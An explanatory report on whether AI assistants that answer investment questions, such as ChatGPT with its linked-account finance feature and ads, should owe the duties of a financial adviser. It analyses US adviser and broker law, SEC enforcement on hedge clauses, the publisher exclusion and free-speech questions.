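# Should AI assistants that answer investment questions owe the duties of a financial adviser?

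## What happens when someone asks an AI assistant where to invest?

People ask general-purpose AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini many questions about money. OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT financial questions. That figure includes questions about budgeting and saving for big purchases, and OpenAI gave no breakdown, so the number who ask what to invest in is smaller but unknown. If it were one in twenty, that would still be more than ten million people a month.

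A user types a question in ordinary words and includes whatever personal details occur to her. The assistant replies within seconds, sometimes with a general explanation and sometimes with the name of a particular fund. It often adds that its reply is not financial advice. If she is on a free plan, an advertisement may follow.

In most rich countries, a person who answers investment questions for a living needs a regulator's permission and owes clients legal duties, starting with a duty to find out enough about them to recommend something sensible. Firms that give investment advice through software owe such duties too. OpenAI says that ChatGPT is not in the business of giving investment advice, and it relies on disclaimers to make this clear. Whether that is good enough is partly a legal question, but it also depends on how well the answers fit the people who ask, whether anyone heeds the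 disclaimers, and whether an advertisement next to the answer changes what people do.

The subject has its own vocabulary, part legal and part commercial:

- General-purpose assistant: an AI system, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers questions on any subject and that its maker did not build as a licensed financial service.
- Robo-adviser: a registered firm that recommends or manages investments by software, usually from a questionnaire.
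- Investment adviser: in US law, a person in the business of advising others, for pay, about securities (shares, bonds, funds and the like).
- Fiduciary duty: the duty to act in the client's best interest, which combines a duty of care and a duty of loyalty.
- Suitability: the requirement that a recommendation fit the customer's circumstances, aims and ability to bear loss.
- Personal recommendation: advice to take a step with a particular investment, which the speaker presents as suitable for a person or bases on that person's circumstances.
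- Regulatory perimeter: the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that do not.
- Disclaimer: a statement limiting what the speaker offers or answers for, such as "this is not financial advice".
- Conflict disclosure: a statement that the speaker has an interest that could bias the advice.
- Hedge clause: a contract term by which an adviser tries to limit its liability to the client.
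- Paid promotion: any content that appears because someone paid for it, whether beside an answer or inside it.
- Answer independence: OpenAI's stated principle that advertisements do not influence what ChatGPT answers.
- Steering: a change in what an assistant recommends that follows the provider's or an advertiser's interest and not the user's.

### Linking bank accounts to ChatGPT

An assistant usually has only what the user tells it. But on 15 May 2026 OpenAI released a preview that let US subscribers to ChatGPT's Pro plan connect their bank, card, brokerage and loan accounts through Plaid, a company whose software passes account data from financial institutions to apps. The connection covers more than 12,000 institutions, including Chase, Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood, according to Quartz. ChatGPT gets read-only access to balances, transactions, investments and debts, but it cannot see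 full account numbers or move money. Pro was expensive for an ordinary saver. Quartz gave its price as $100 a month and The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account* gave it as $200; OpenAI has sold it at both prices.

OpenAI illustrated the feature with a user who wants to save a little more over the next few months. Without linked accounts, ChatGPT gave general advice, such as canceling unused subscriptions and automating a transfer on payday. With linked accounts, it used the user's $110,000 salary and about three months of spending to propose a $450 monthly cap on dining and an automatic $500 transfer to savings. OpenAI also described a later stage, with the tax software firm Intuit, in which a user could go from a credit card recommendation to an application without leaving ChatGPT.

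In the same announcement, OpenAI cautions that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". On its help page, *Finances in ChatGPT*, the company adds that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary or a registered investment adviser, that its responses are for information and planning only, and that users are responsible for their own decisions. The Next Web objected that OpenAI had designed the product to feel like professional advice despite the caveat, and saw the risk in that mismatch. OpenAI's own account of the feature partly supports this objection. The company wrote that a helpful response has to take account of a person's income, debts, goals and timing, which a human adviser would also ask about at a first meeting.

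OpenAI worked with more than 50 finance professionals on an internal benchmark to measure how well its models handle difficult personal finance tasks. The default model scored 79 out of 100 and the Pro model scored 82.5. The score is a weighted blend of expert grades and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often an answer was accurate and well argued but unsuitable for the person who asked.

OpenAI first offered the preview only to Pro subscribers, then opened it to the cheaper Plus plan on 25 June. On 2 October, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, it began extending the feature to US users of Free and of Go, its low-cost paid plan. Those are the two plans that carry advertising, so a single account has been able to have both ads and bank data since October. No account could have both in May, when The Next Web raised concerns about combining them in one product, because only Pro had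 the preview then and Pro has no ads.

### Who may advertise, and where an ad may appear

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go plans. In its launch statement, OpenAI said ads would not influence answers or appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics" (*Δοκιμές διαφημίσεων στο ChatGPT* ["Testing ads in ChatGPT"], 2026, Greek edition with the English text intact). Finance is not among the examples, but most readers would take "regulated" to cover it.

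OpenAI evidently read it that way too, because two months later, in April 2026, it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations involving medical, legal or financial advice, according to the changelog in its *Ad policies*. Company spokesperson Taya Christianson told Marketing Brew, in *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*, that OpenAI was not putting ads widely into financial conversations but might show them in limited circumstances, for instance to recommend budgeting or financial education tools in response to a broad question. In May the company opened the ad programme to more financial brands. The trading app Robinhood has run ads on ChatGPT, and users can also link their Robinhood accounts to it.

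These changes are easy to misread because OpenAI has separate rules for placement (which conversations may include any ads) and eligibility (which businesses may buy ads and for what products). Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* drew this distinction in August 2026. It also noted that the February statement still contained its original promise about regulated topics, although OpenAI had updated the page three times for other reasons. Anyone who relied on that page since April would have misunderstood the placement rules.

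The 20 November 2026 version of OpenAI's ad eligibility rules lets the company approve US financial advertisers case by case in ten categories, including brokerages and other investing services, financial planning, credit cards, mortgages, personal loans and insurance. OpenAI may ask for proof of a licence. It refuses ads for debt settlement, credit repair and alternative investments such as bullion, and outside the United States it prohibits financial ads unless it has approved them.

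The placement rules bar ads from conversations that show personal vulnerability, such as "serious financial hardship". OpenAI considers the subject of the conversation, whether that subject is central, and whether the user discloses a sensitive situation. A passing reference does not necessarily rule out an ad. The protection therefore depends heavily on what the user reveals, and the system has little to detect when someone in real trouble asks only a neutral question about funds.

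When ChatGPT does show an ad, it appears below the answer with a label. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the company chooses the ad based on its relevance to the conversation and advertisers' bids, among other signals. ChatGPT cannot see the ad unless the user shares it, and advertisers cannot change the reply. Free users can remove ads by paying for Plus or Pro, or by accepting fewer messages and tools. Under OpenAI's *Advertising Terms*, OpenAI controls where an ad appears and how it is labelled, while the advertiser alone is responsible for the ad's legal compliance, including any disclosures the law requires. An approved brokerage is therefore responsible for its own ad but not for the answer above it, and OpenAI's check of the brokerage's licence does not cover that answer.

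It is hard to say how often ads appear in answers to questions about savings. Search Engine Journal reported that the research firm SE Ranking ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July 2026 and got an ad on about 26% of them. But SE Ranking sells ad-tracking tools and chose commercial prompts, so the rate for a question like "what should I do with my pension?" could be much lower.

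A ChatGPT account can now have both linked finances and ads, but OpenAI does not say on either feature's help page whether linked account data can affect which ads the user sees. When personalisation is on, the signals OpenAI lists for choosing ads include the current conversation and ChatGPT's personalised replies in it. A reply that discusses the user's card balance would seem to qualify. On the other hand, OpenAI describes the "financial memories" that ChatGPT stores as serving financial conversations specifically, and it does not give advertisers access to chats or memories. OpenAI may well keep ads away from conversations that draw on linked accounts, but neither help page contains a rule that it must.

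### What other companies do

Anthropic, by contrast, committed in *Claude is a space to think* to keeping Claude free of ads, including sponsored links beside conversations, because it believes Claude should act unambiguously in its users' interests. Claude still got its own finance feature on 5 November 2026, as Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Now Claude can help with your finances too*. Two days later, Chen (2026) compared it with OpenAI's in *Claude Personal Finance vs. ChatGPT Finances* and found that both offer to examine a user's bank accounts in detail, with different privacy settings. Going without advertisers removes one source of conflicts of interest, but it does not make a recommendation suit the person who receives it.

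Google is moving towards more advertising. In October 2026 it extended ads in AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine, to ten more countries, and in the United States it began placing them in follow-up questions as well (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). Google promises to label the ads clearly. For the Gemini app, the evidence is a job listing for an engineering director at Google DeepMind to build ads that draw on several messages in a chat (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*). The listing is evidence of Google's intentions, but not of when the ads would appear. Drawing on several messages matters for financial questions because users tend to reveal their age, debts and worries over the course of a conversation.

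Microsoft has shown ads in its assistant Copilot since 2023, when it was called Bing Chat. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and said in early 2026 that it was phasing ads out. Perplexity added a Plaid connection for consumers' brokerage, bank and card accounts on 14 May 2026, one day before OpenAI did.

### The $80,000 question

Suppose a woman in the United States types into the free version of ChatGPT, "I have $80,000, which fund should I buy?" She is 61, will retire in four years, and owes $6,000 on a credit card with a 22% interest rate. She would share these details if prompted, but the reply contains no questions. It names a fund and includes a disclaimer that this is not financial advice. An ad for a brokerage appears below the reply.

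The fund may be a good one, and a saver of 30 with no debts could send the same sentence, get the same answer and do well. But the missing facts matter for this woman. Paying off her card would save her about $1,320 a year in interest with certainty, which no fund can match. Her retirement date matters even more. If the fund holds only shares and the market falls by a third just before she stops work, her $80,000 becomes roughly $53,000, and she will have no salary to live on while she waits for a recovery.

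The case is invented, but OpenAI's written rules allow every part of it. She is an adult on a plan with ads, brokerages are an eligible category, and a request for financial advice no longer blocks an ad by default. Christianson's examples of suitable ads were tamer than a brokerage ad under a question about which fund to buy, so OpenAI may be stricter in practice than its rules require. Mentioning her $6,000 card debt would probably not have blocked the ad, since few people would call that serious hardship for someone with $80,000 in hand.

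If she linked her accounts, ChatGPT could see her card balance, although OpenAI warns that some institutions do not share interest rates. Her bank records do not include her retirement date, so ChatGPT would still have to ask for it unless she had already mentioned it.

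## What does the law require of someone who gives investment advice?

If the woman with $80,000 had asked a professional investment adviser in the United States, the adviser would have owed her a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. Congress passed the Act as the last in a series of laws responding to the crash of 1929. The Act forbids advisers to defraud or deceive their clients but does not define the fiduciary duty. The courts and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets, have derived advisers' obligations from that prohibition. Only someone who counts as an adviser owes the duty, and a separate body of law defines who counts as one.

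### The newsletter that bought before its readers

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Capital Gains Research Bureau, Inc.* (1963). Capital Gains Research Bureau mailed a monthly report to about 5,000 subscribers, who each paid $18 a year. Six times between March and November 1960, the firm bought a company's shares, recommended them to subscribers as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit after the price rose a few days later. The SEC sought an injunction to make the firm tell its subscribers about this practice, which traders call scalping.

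The lower courts refused. They gave "fraud" and "deceit" their old technical meaning, which required the SEC to show that the firm intended to injure its clients or that the clients had lost money. The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Congress had recognised the adviser as a fiduciary and had wanted to "eliminate, or at least to expose, all conflicts of interest" that might bias the advice, consciously or not. Someone who profits from a quick jump in price may choose a share for that reason without noticing, and the reader can allow for the motive only if she knows about it. So the SEC did not have to prove intent or injury. The firm argued that it honestly believed in its recommendations, but the Court held that this was no defence.

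The Court imposed a mild remedy, requiring disclosure but leaving open whether an adviser must stop trading altogether in the securities it recommends. But its reasoning applies broadly, because the wrong is the undisclosed incentive, and a court doesn't have to determine what the adviser intended. That would be useful if the adviser were software, whose "intent" is hard even to define.

### Care and loyalty

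The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) is its fullest account of the duty. It explains what care and loyalty each require, and it applies to robo-advisers as well as human advisers.

The duty of care first requires an adviser to know the client. Before advising an ordinary saver, an adviser should at least make reasonable inquiries about her financial situation, financial sophistication, investment experience and goals. A full financial plan generally also requires asking about her income, existing investments, assets and debts, marital status, tax status and insurance. The adviser can usually rely on what the client says, and is not at fault if she misled him.

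The adviser then needs a reasonable belief that the advice is in the particular client's best interest. The adviser must consider whether the client is able and willing to bear the risks, and must investigate the investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information. Cost is one factor among many. An adviser may recommend a more expensive fund for good reason, and one who picks the cheapest without further analysis has not met the duty. An adviser who told every client to buy a low-cost index fund would also fall short of this standard, even though that advice is often sound.

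How long the duty of care lasts depends on what the adviser and client have agreed. An adviser who takes a yearly percentage of the client's assets has to keep monitoring the portfolio and update the client's profile when, say, the client retires. An adviser who sells a single plan for a single fee probably has no duty to monitor, unless they have agreed otherwise. If the adviser also chooses the broker who carries out the client's trades, the duty of care includes seeking the most favourable overall terms for those trades.

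Loyalty means the adviser must not put its own interest ahead of the client's. It must either eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully and fairly enough for the client to give informed consent. The SEC considers disclosure inadequate if the adviser says only that it has "conflicts", or says that it "may" receive a payment when it already does.

The SEC is more lenient about consent. A client can consent implicitly, by reading the disclosure and continuing the relationship, and the adviser does not have to check that she understood it. But the adviser cannot rely on her consent if it knew or should have known that she did not understand. If a conflict is too complicated to explain to an ordinary saver, the adviser has to remove the conflict or reduce it enough to explain. Consent also does not excuse poor advice, so a fund must be in the client's best interest even if she has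 accepted the adviser's disclosed commission on it.

The final text is weaker than the SEC's 2018 draft in one respect. The draft required advisers to put the client's interest "first". A trade group for asset managers objected that this went beyond existing law, and the SEC changed the wording so that an adviser must not "subordinate" the client's interest to its own. The SEC still treats "first" as a plain-English way of explaining the duty to ordinary clients. Read literally, though, the final wording would allow an adviser to weigh the two interests equally.

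The SEC enforces these requirements through section 206 of the Act. One part of the section requires proof of intent or something close to it, but an adviser can violate section 206(2) through negligence alone.

### What brokers owe

Many of the people who recommend investments are brokers, who carry out trades for customers and often earn a commission on each. Their standard for ordinary customers is in the eCFR's *Regulation best interest* (the eCFR is the US government's online edition of federal regulations). It applies when a broker recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a person who will use the recommendation mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at that moment, and does so by meeting four obligations:

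- Disclosure: the broker tells the customer in writing, before or at the time of the recommendation, in what capacity it is acting, what she will pay, what limits there are on the products it can recommend, and all material facts about its conflicts of interest.
- Care: the broker understands the risks, rewards and costs of the investment, and has a reasonable basis to believe that it is in this customer's best interest.
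- Conflict of interest: the firm has written policies for finding conflicts and disclosing or eliminating them. It must reduce incentives that could lead individual staff to put themselves first, and abolish sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to selling particular securities within a limited period.
- Compliance: the firm maintains and enforces policies designed to achieve compliance with the whole regulation.

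An older rule remains in force alongside it. *2111. Suitability*, issued by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, sets three tests. Under the reasonable-basis test, the broker must have grounds to think that the recommendation suits at least some investors. Under the customer-specific test, it must suit the particular customer. Under the quantitative test, a series of trades must not be excessive taken together, even if each one looks sensible alone. This last test is meant to catch brokers who trade a customer's account repeatedly to earn commissions.

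Since 30 June 2020, Rule 2111 has not applied to any recommendation that Regulation Best Interest covers, so it now applies mainly to recommendations made to institutional customers. FINRA reasoned that a broker who meets the best interest standard necessarily meets the suitability standard. The three tests still protect ordinary customers because the care obligation includes a stronger version of each.

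Both rules use the same list of what a broker should know about a customer: age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash, tolerance for risk, and anything else the customer discloses. Under Rule 2111, a broker who leaves out an item must have a specific, documented reason to think it irrelevant. The rule also allows brokers to explain diversification, inflation or the past returns of shares and bonds without this information, provided they do not recommend a particular security.

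In practice, the duties of brokers and advisers differ mainly in when they apply. The SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care* explains that an adviser's duty covers the entire relationship, while Regulation Best Interest applies only when a broker makes a recommendation. When recommending a fund to a saver, both must make much the same inquiry.

European law imposes similar duties more explicitly. Under MiFID II, the European Union's main law on investment services, a firm that gives investment advice must find out about the client's knowledge and experience, finances (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). If it cannot get the information it needs, it must not make a recommendation. It must also give retail clients a written statement of how the advice suits them. The firm is no less responsible when software does the assessment. Britain kept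 these rules after leaving the EU, in chapter 9A of the Financial Conduct Authority's conduct of business rulebook, known as COBS. Chapter 9 sets similar requirements for advice outside the rules Britain took from MiFID, such as much advice on personal pensions. It also forbids a personal recommendation when the firm lacks the necessary information.

### Can an adviser disclaim the duty?

Section 215(a) of the Advisers Act, under *Validity of contracts* in the U.S. Code, voids any provision "binding any person to waive compliance" with the Act. A blanket waiver of the Act's protection is therefore void, even if the client signs it. But advisers also limit what they owe in less extreme ways, and the law does not treat all of these alike.

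An adviser can limit the service, for example to a single consultation or to advice on one account with no monitoring afterwards, if the adviser fully discloses the limits and the client gives informed consent. The duty then covers only the agreed service, but advising an ordinary saver still requires some understanding of her circumstances.

The duty of loyalty also allows an adviser to disclose a conflict of interest and obtain the client's consent to it. For example, an adviser may tell a client that he earns a fee from a fund company, and the client then decides whether to accept the conflict.

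An adviser cannot disclaim the fiduciary duty. The SEC gives three examples of provisions that are inconsistent with the Act, however sophisticated the client is: a statement that the adviser will not act as a fiduciary, a blanket waiver of all conflicts, and a waiver of any specific obligation under the Act. It supports this with a passage from the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American common law. A client who signs a general release cannot judge the risk as she could when consenting to a specific transaction, because she does not yet know what the adviser might do with the release.

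Hedge clauses are harder to classify because they usually leave the duty alone and limit the client's right to sue over it. That limit matters because the Act gives clients few remedies. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that a client may ask a court to undo a contract that the Act makes void and recover what she paid, less the value of what she received, but may not claim damages for a breach of section 206. For damages she often has to rely on state law, and if a clause leads her to believe she has given up those claims, she may never call a lawyer.

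The SEC considers a hedge clause, which purports to limit an adviser's liability, unlawful if it misleads the client. Whether it does depends on the facts, including how sophisticated the client is. For retail clients, the SEC sees "few (if any) circumstances" in which a clause could lawfully purport to remove liability that the client cannot waive. Adding a savings clause, which states that the client keeps her non-waivable rights, usually makes no difference.

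The SEC applied this view in *In the Matter of Comprehensive Capital Management, Inc* (2022), which concerned a New Jersey firm with about $63 million under management. The firm's original contract had clients hold it harmless from "all claims", followed by a savings clause about federal securities law. The SEC found no evidence that ordinary clients would understand the savings clause, since the firm neither assessed their knowledge of the law nor had any policy for explaining it to them. In May 2019 the firm told SEC examiners that it would not enforce the clause, but it did not tell its clients. A revised contract then said the firm would be liable only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. This misstated the law, because ordinary negligence can breach the Act. The firm's compliance manual said that its contracts contained no hedge clauses.

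Comprehensive Capital paid a $300,000 penalty, plus about $75,000 in repayments and interest, according to the SEC (2022). The total is a poor guide to the penalty for a hedge clause alone, because much of it concerned other misconduct, including overcharging eleven clients, and because this was the third SEC action against the firm since 2013.

The clauses in the SEC's *In the Matter of ClearPath Capital Partners, LLC* (2024) were more difficult. One excused the firm's good-faith conduct unless it was grossly negligent, wilful or "a breach of applicable law". The SEC found this clause misleading when read as a whole because a retail client might conclude that she had no claim, even though a lawyer could argue that the exception preserved all her rights under the Act. A separate agreement, for investors in one of ClearPath's private funds, went much further and had them irrevocably waive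 certain claims for breach of fiduciary duty. ClearPath paid $65,000 for these clauses and for failing to deliver audited accounts on time.

The SEC has held this position under chairs appointed by presidents of both parties. Its January 2026 order, *In the Matter of FamilyWealth Advisers, LLC and FamilyWealth Asset Management, LLC* (2026), again relied on its 2019 interpretation. One contract in that case required clients to indemnify the two firms even for the firms' own violations of securities law. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Settles with Two Advisers for Anti-Fraud, Assignment and Custody Violations* (2026) reports penalties totaling $150,000, which again covered other violations too. A March 2024 order against the automated adviser Global Predictions also involved hedge clauses, according to the law firm Stradley Ronon (2024).

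Comprehensive Capital, ClearPath and the FamilyWealth firms all settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, so no court tested the SEC's reasoning, and the findings bind nobody else. A firm that fought such a case might argue that a literally accurate savings clause cannot deceive anyone. The SEC would answer that the clause should be judged by its effect on an ordinary client, who cannot tell which of her rights the law lets her sign away. The SEC's argument seems better than the firm's when the client is someone like the woman in the example, and weaker when the client is a pension fund with its own lawyers.

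### The $80,000 question, put to a human adviser

Suppose the woman asks a registered adviser which fund to buy, and the adviser immediately names a respectable fund that holds only shares, adding that this is not financial advice. Under the broker's tests, the recommendation would have a reasonable basis, since the fund suits plenty of investors. The quantitative test would not apply, because she is making a single purchase. The recommendation would fail the test of whether the fund suits her, because the adviser cannot know that without asking her.

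It would not help the adviser that she had signed nothing yet. The SEC says that an adviser should know enough about a prospective client to have a reasonable basis before advising on investment strategy or the type of account to use. To recommend a fund properly, the adviser would have had to ask something like this:

- How old are you, and when do you plan to stop working?
- What is the money for, and when will you need to start spending it?
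- What do you owe, and at what interest rates?
- What else do you have, including pensions, savings and property?
- What do you earn and spend, and how much cash could you reach in an emergency?
- Is the $80,000 in a retirement account or an ordinary one, and what is your tax position?
- Does anyone depend on your income, or do you depend on someone else's?
- What have you invested in before, and how well do you understand what you bought?
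- How large a loss could you afford, and how large a loss could you put up with before you sold?

No rule prescribes these exact questions, and a narrow consultation might need fewer, but it would be hard to leave out age, debts and purpose. Here the answers change the advice. Paying off the card first leaves her $74,000 to invest. If she puts it all into shares and they fall by a third just before she retires, she loses about $24,700. If she puts half into shares and half into something that holds its value, she loses about $12,300. The right split depends on what else she owns, so the adviser has to ask. If she also has a generous pension and a house with no mortgage, she may be able to take the larger loss calmly.

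If the client would rather not answer the adviser's questions, the adviser can still explain how share funds and bond funds differ without recommending either. In the EU and Britain, the firm would not be allowed to recommend one.

The adviser who skipped the questions would be in breach even if the fund did well, because the SEC does not have to prove a loss. If a brokerage also paid the adviser for each customer who opened an account, the adviser would have to tell the client about that specific arrangement. A general statement such as "we may receive compensation from partners" would be too vague.

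The closing line about financial advice would not rescue the answer either. It does not limit the service in any definite way, since the adviser has just recommended a fund, and it discloses no conflict. It could only serve to deny the duty, which the Act does not allow an adviser to do. Under FINRA Rule 2111, brokers likewise "cannot disclaim any responsibilities under the suitability rule." OpenAI says on its help page that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary, which is almost word for word the SEC's first example of a forbidden waiver. A registered adviser would violate the Act by making that statement, but OpenAI's statement could be true if the company is not an investment adviser.

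## When does an assistant's answer count as investment advice in the United States?

The definition of an investment adviser in section 202(a)(11) of the Advisers Act, found in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers any person who "for compensation, engages in the business of advising others" about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. A "person" is a human being or a company, so the definition can cover an assistant's provider but not the software itself. Whether a provider such as OpenAI is covered depends on what it does and is paid for, even if it says it is not an investment adviser.

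A provider that meets the definition and fits none of its exclusions must register or qualify for an exemption. The U.S. Code's *Registration of investment advisers* bars advisers that do neither from doing business across state lines. The provider owes the fiduciary duty either way, because section 206 also applies to unregistered advisers.

The most useful guidance on the definition is the SEC's *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners* (Release IA-1092), which its staff wrote in 1987 with the association of state securities regulators. It deals with financial planners, pension consultants and the agents of athletes and entertainers, who gave investment advice as part of a wider service, as a general-purpose assistant does. The release is a staff opinion that courts do not have to follow. It also interprets the adviser laws that about 40 states had at the time,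 most of them much like the federal Act, so a state regulator could take up the question even if the SEC did not.

### Is it advice about securities?

Someone who recommends a particular share or fund is plainly advising about securities. The staff also counted comparisons of securities with other kinds of investment, which would include a reply that compares a share fund with a rental property. Recommending an investment manager can also count, depending on the circumstances, so an assistant that tells a user to open an account with a certain robo-adviser may be giving such advice even if it never mentions a fund.

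Much of what assistants tell people about money falls outside the Act because it doesn't concern securities. The dining budget and savings transfer that OpenAI used to advertise its finance feature are examples. The Act also excludes anyone who advises only on US government securities and certain similar ones. An assistant that recommended only Treasury bonds would therefore not be an adviser under the Act, though it could still harm a user by recommending thirty-year bonds for money she needs next spring.

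### Is the provider in the business of giving it?

Under the release, a person is "in the business" if any one of these is true:

- The person holds himself out as an investment adviser or as someone who provides investment advice.
- The person receives a clearly definable charge for advice about securities, or earns a payment when the client acts on the advice.
- The person gives specific investment advice on more than "rare, isolated and non-periodic instances".

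OpenAI's statements that ChatGPT is not a registered adviser help only on the question of whether the company holds itself out as an investment adviser. They don't affect whether ChatGPT gives specific advice, which is the harder test for an assistant to avoid meeting.

The staff defined "specific" broadly, to include recommendations of a category of securities, such as mutual funds or medical technology shares, and recommendations to put certain percentages of one's money into bonds or growth funds. The definition excludes only very general suggestions, such as dividing one's assets among securities, life insurance and tangible property. "Put it in a low-cost index fund" is probably specific advice, even though it names no product.

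Under the release, advice need not be a person's main activity or any particular share of it, as long as it occurs with some regularity. OpenAI would therefore have a weak argument if it said that such replies make up a tiny part of what ChatGPT does. If ChatGPT recommended a fund or a type of fund to one in a thousand of the 200 million people who ask it financial questions each month, that would be 200,000 people a month.

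A better defence is that OpenAI offers a tool for answering any question, and the user decides to ask about funds. Search engines lead people to pages that recommend funds, and regulators do not treat them as advisers for doing so. But a traditional search engine points to what other people have written, while an assistant writes the recommendation itself. The defence is also harder for OpenAI to make now that ChatGPT has a personal finance feature.

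### What is the provider paid for?

The staff read "compensation" as any economic benefit. A single fee for a bundle of services counts if the bundle includes investment advice, and the money does not have to come from the person who gets the advice. A planner who charges nothing for a consultation but earns a commission from an insurer receives compensation.

On this reading, a ChatGPT subscription qualifies because the subscriber pays for a bundle that includes answers about investments. Advertising probably qualifies too. When a brokerage pays to appear below a reply about funds, OpenAI earns money from that conversation, and it chose the ad partly because it was relevant to the conversation.

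Jiaying Jiang, a law professor, takes the contrary view that AI companies are not paid for investment advice. The Act's wording gives this some support because it ties compensation to advising, and a subscriber pays the same whether or not she asks about investments. If any revenue were enough, the compensation requirement would exclude hardly any business, and even a bar would count as paid for its bartender's stock tips. On the other hand, the staff applied the release to sports agents, even though clients hire them largely to negotiate contracts. OpenAI also differs from the bar because answers are the product it sells.

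Jiang's position is most convincing for users of the free version of Claude, who pay nothing and see no ads. It was least convincing for ChatGPT's finance feature when only paying subscribers could use it, because part of their fee arguably paid for the feature. Free users now have the feature too, and for them the argument depends on whether advertising revenue counts as compensation.

### The publisher's exclusion

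A provider that meets all three elements may still qualify for an exclusion. The Act excludes lawyers, accountants, engineers and teachers whose advice is solely incidental to their profession, but the staff limited this exclusion to people who actually practise one of those professions, so OpenAI could not qualify as a teacher by calling its answers educational. The exclusion that might fit is the one for the publisher of a "bona fide" newspaper, magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation".

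The Supreme Court interpreted it in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). In 1981 the SEC revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm because he had been convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money. He went on publishing investment newsletters. The main one cost $39 a year, had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers at different times, and contained general market commentary and recommendations to buy, sell or hold particular shares. The SEC sued to stop him. It did not show that the newsletters contained anything false, or that Lowe had traded on his own tips as Capital Gains did.

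All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for five of them that Congress had been concerned with advisers who deal with clients person to person, because such advisers can win a client's trust and abuse it. A newsletter that anyone can buy, with the same text for every buyer, does not create the same danger. Lowe's newsletters offered no advice "attuned to any specific portfolio or to any client's particular needs". As long as his communications with subscribers stayed entirely impersonal, the Court presumed they fell within the exclusion.

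Stevens also interpreted the exclusion's other terms. "Bona fide" meant disinterested commentary, not a tout's promotional material. "General and regular" meant that the publisher did not time its issues to particular market events. The Court applied this generously to Lowe, whose letter was supposed to come out twice a month but had appeared only eight times in fifteen months.

### Is an answer to one person a publication?

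A provider can point to real similarities with Lowe. It sells the same model to everyone on an open market and does not know any user personally. If 10,000 people type the same sentence about $80,000 and get much the same reply, the reply resembles a page of a reference book that they all consulted.

An assistant writes its reply for one person, in private, whereas a newsletter exists before the reader asks for it, and other readers can see and criticise it. A text with one reader is hard to describe as having "general circulation", even if the software that wrote it is in general use. The trial court in Lowe's case let him keep publishing but barred him from giving subscribers information by telephone, in person or by individual letter, and a chatbot's reply is more like an individual letter than a newsletter.

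Lowe's newsletters were protected because they took no account of anyone's needs, so the comparison with him no longer holds once an assistant uses what a user says about her age, debts and plans. In *SEC v. Park* (2000), a federal court in Chicago let the SEC proceed against an internet stock-picker known as Tokyo Joe, who ran a paid website and, according to the SEC, also advised subscribers individually by email and in a chat room. The court did not accept that the website made him a publisher as a matter of law.

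Newspapers can carry ads from brokerages and still be bona fide, so OpenAI should not lose the exclusion for showing an ad below an answer, as long as the answer is independent of the ad. If advertisers could influence which funds ChatGPT named, OpenAI would look much more like the tout Stevens had in mind.

### Can the government license this kind of speech?

Lowe had also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech entitled him to publish. The majority avoided that question by deciding the case on the exclusion. Justice Byron White, joined by two other justices, thought that the exclusion did not cover Lowe but that the First Amendment protected his right to publish.

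White reasoned that the answer depends on whether the adviser has a personal relationship with the client. In his view, the government may license someone who takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for her based on her circumstances, because that person is practising a profession. But it may not require a licence to address the public without knowing any reader's circumstances, because that is speech. A federal court in Washington followed this reasoning in *Taucher v. Born* (1999), when it held that the government could not make people register before selling impersonal advice on commodity trading. The plaintiffs provided some of their advice as software.

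An AI company could use these cases to argue that a registration requirement would stop it from answering questions on one subject until it had permission, and would keep willing listeners from hearing the answers. It could add that White's view of professions has lost support. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices that California required in pregnancy centres, the Supreme Court declined to treat "professional speech" as a separate category with weaker protection.

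There are several replies, some stronger than others. *NIFLA* left states free to regulate professional conduct even when that incidentally burdens speech, and the Court did not rule out a better argument for treating professionals differently. In *Upsolve v. James* (2025), a federal appeals court considered a non-profit that wanted people without law degrees to give free advice to New Yorkers facing debt-collection suits. The court agreed that New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice restricted speech, but it applied a test that is easier for the government to pass and threw out an order protecting the non-profit. Advising someone about her own lawsuit closely resembles advising her about her savings.

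Another appeals court ruling, *CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000), dealt with software that signaled when to buy and sell currency futures. Its sellers had urged customers to follow the signals without second-guessing them. The court saw the signals as closer to commands to a machine than to speech, and it upheld a registration requirement. The ruling would matter more for an AI agent that trades automatically than for ChatGPT, because a ChatGPT user can ask why it chose a fund and then ignore the answer.

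Courts also haven't settled whether an assistant's output is anyone's speech. In a preliminary ruling in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida said she was not yet prepared to hold that a companion chatbot's output was speech. Even if a model has no rights of its own, its users may have a right to receive its output.

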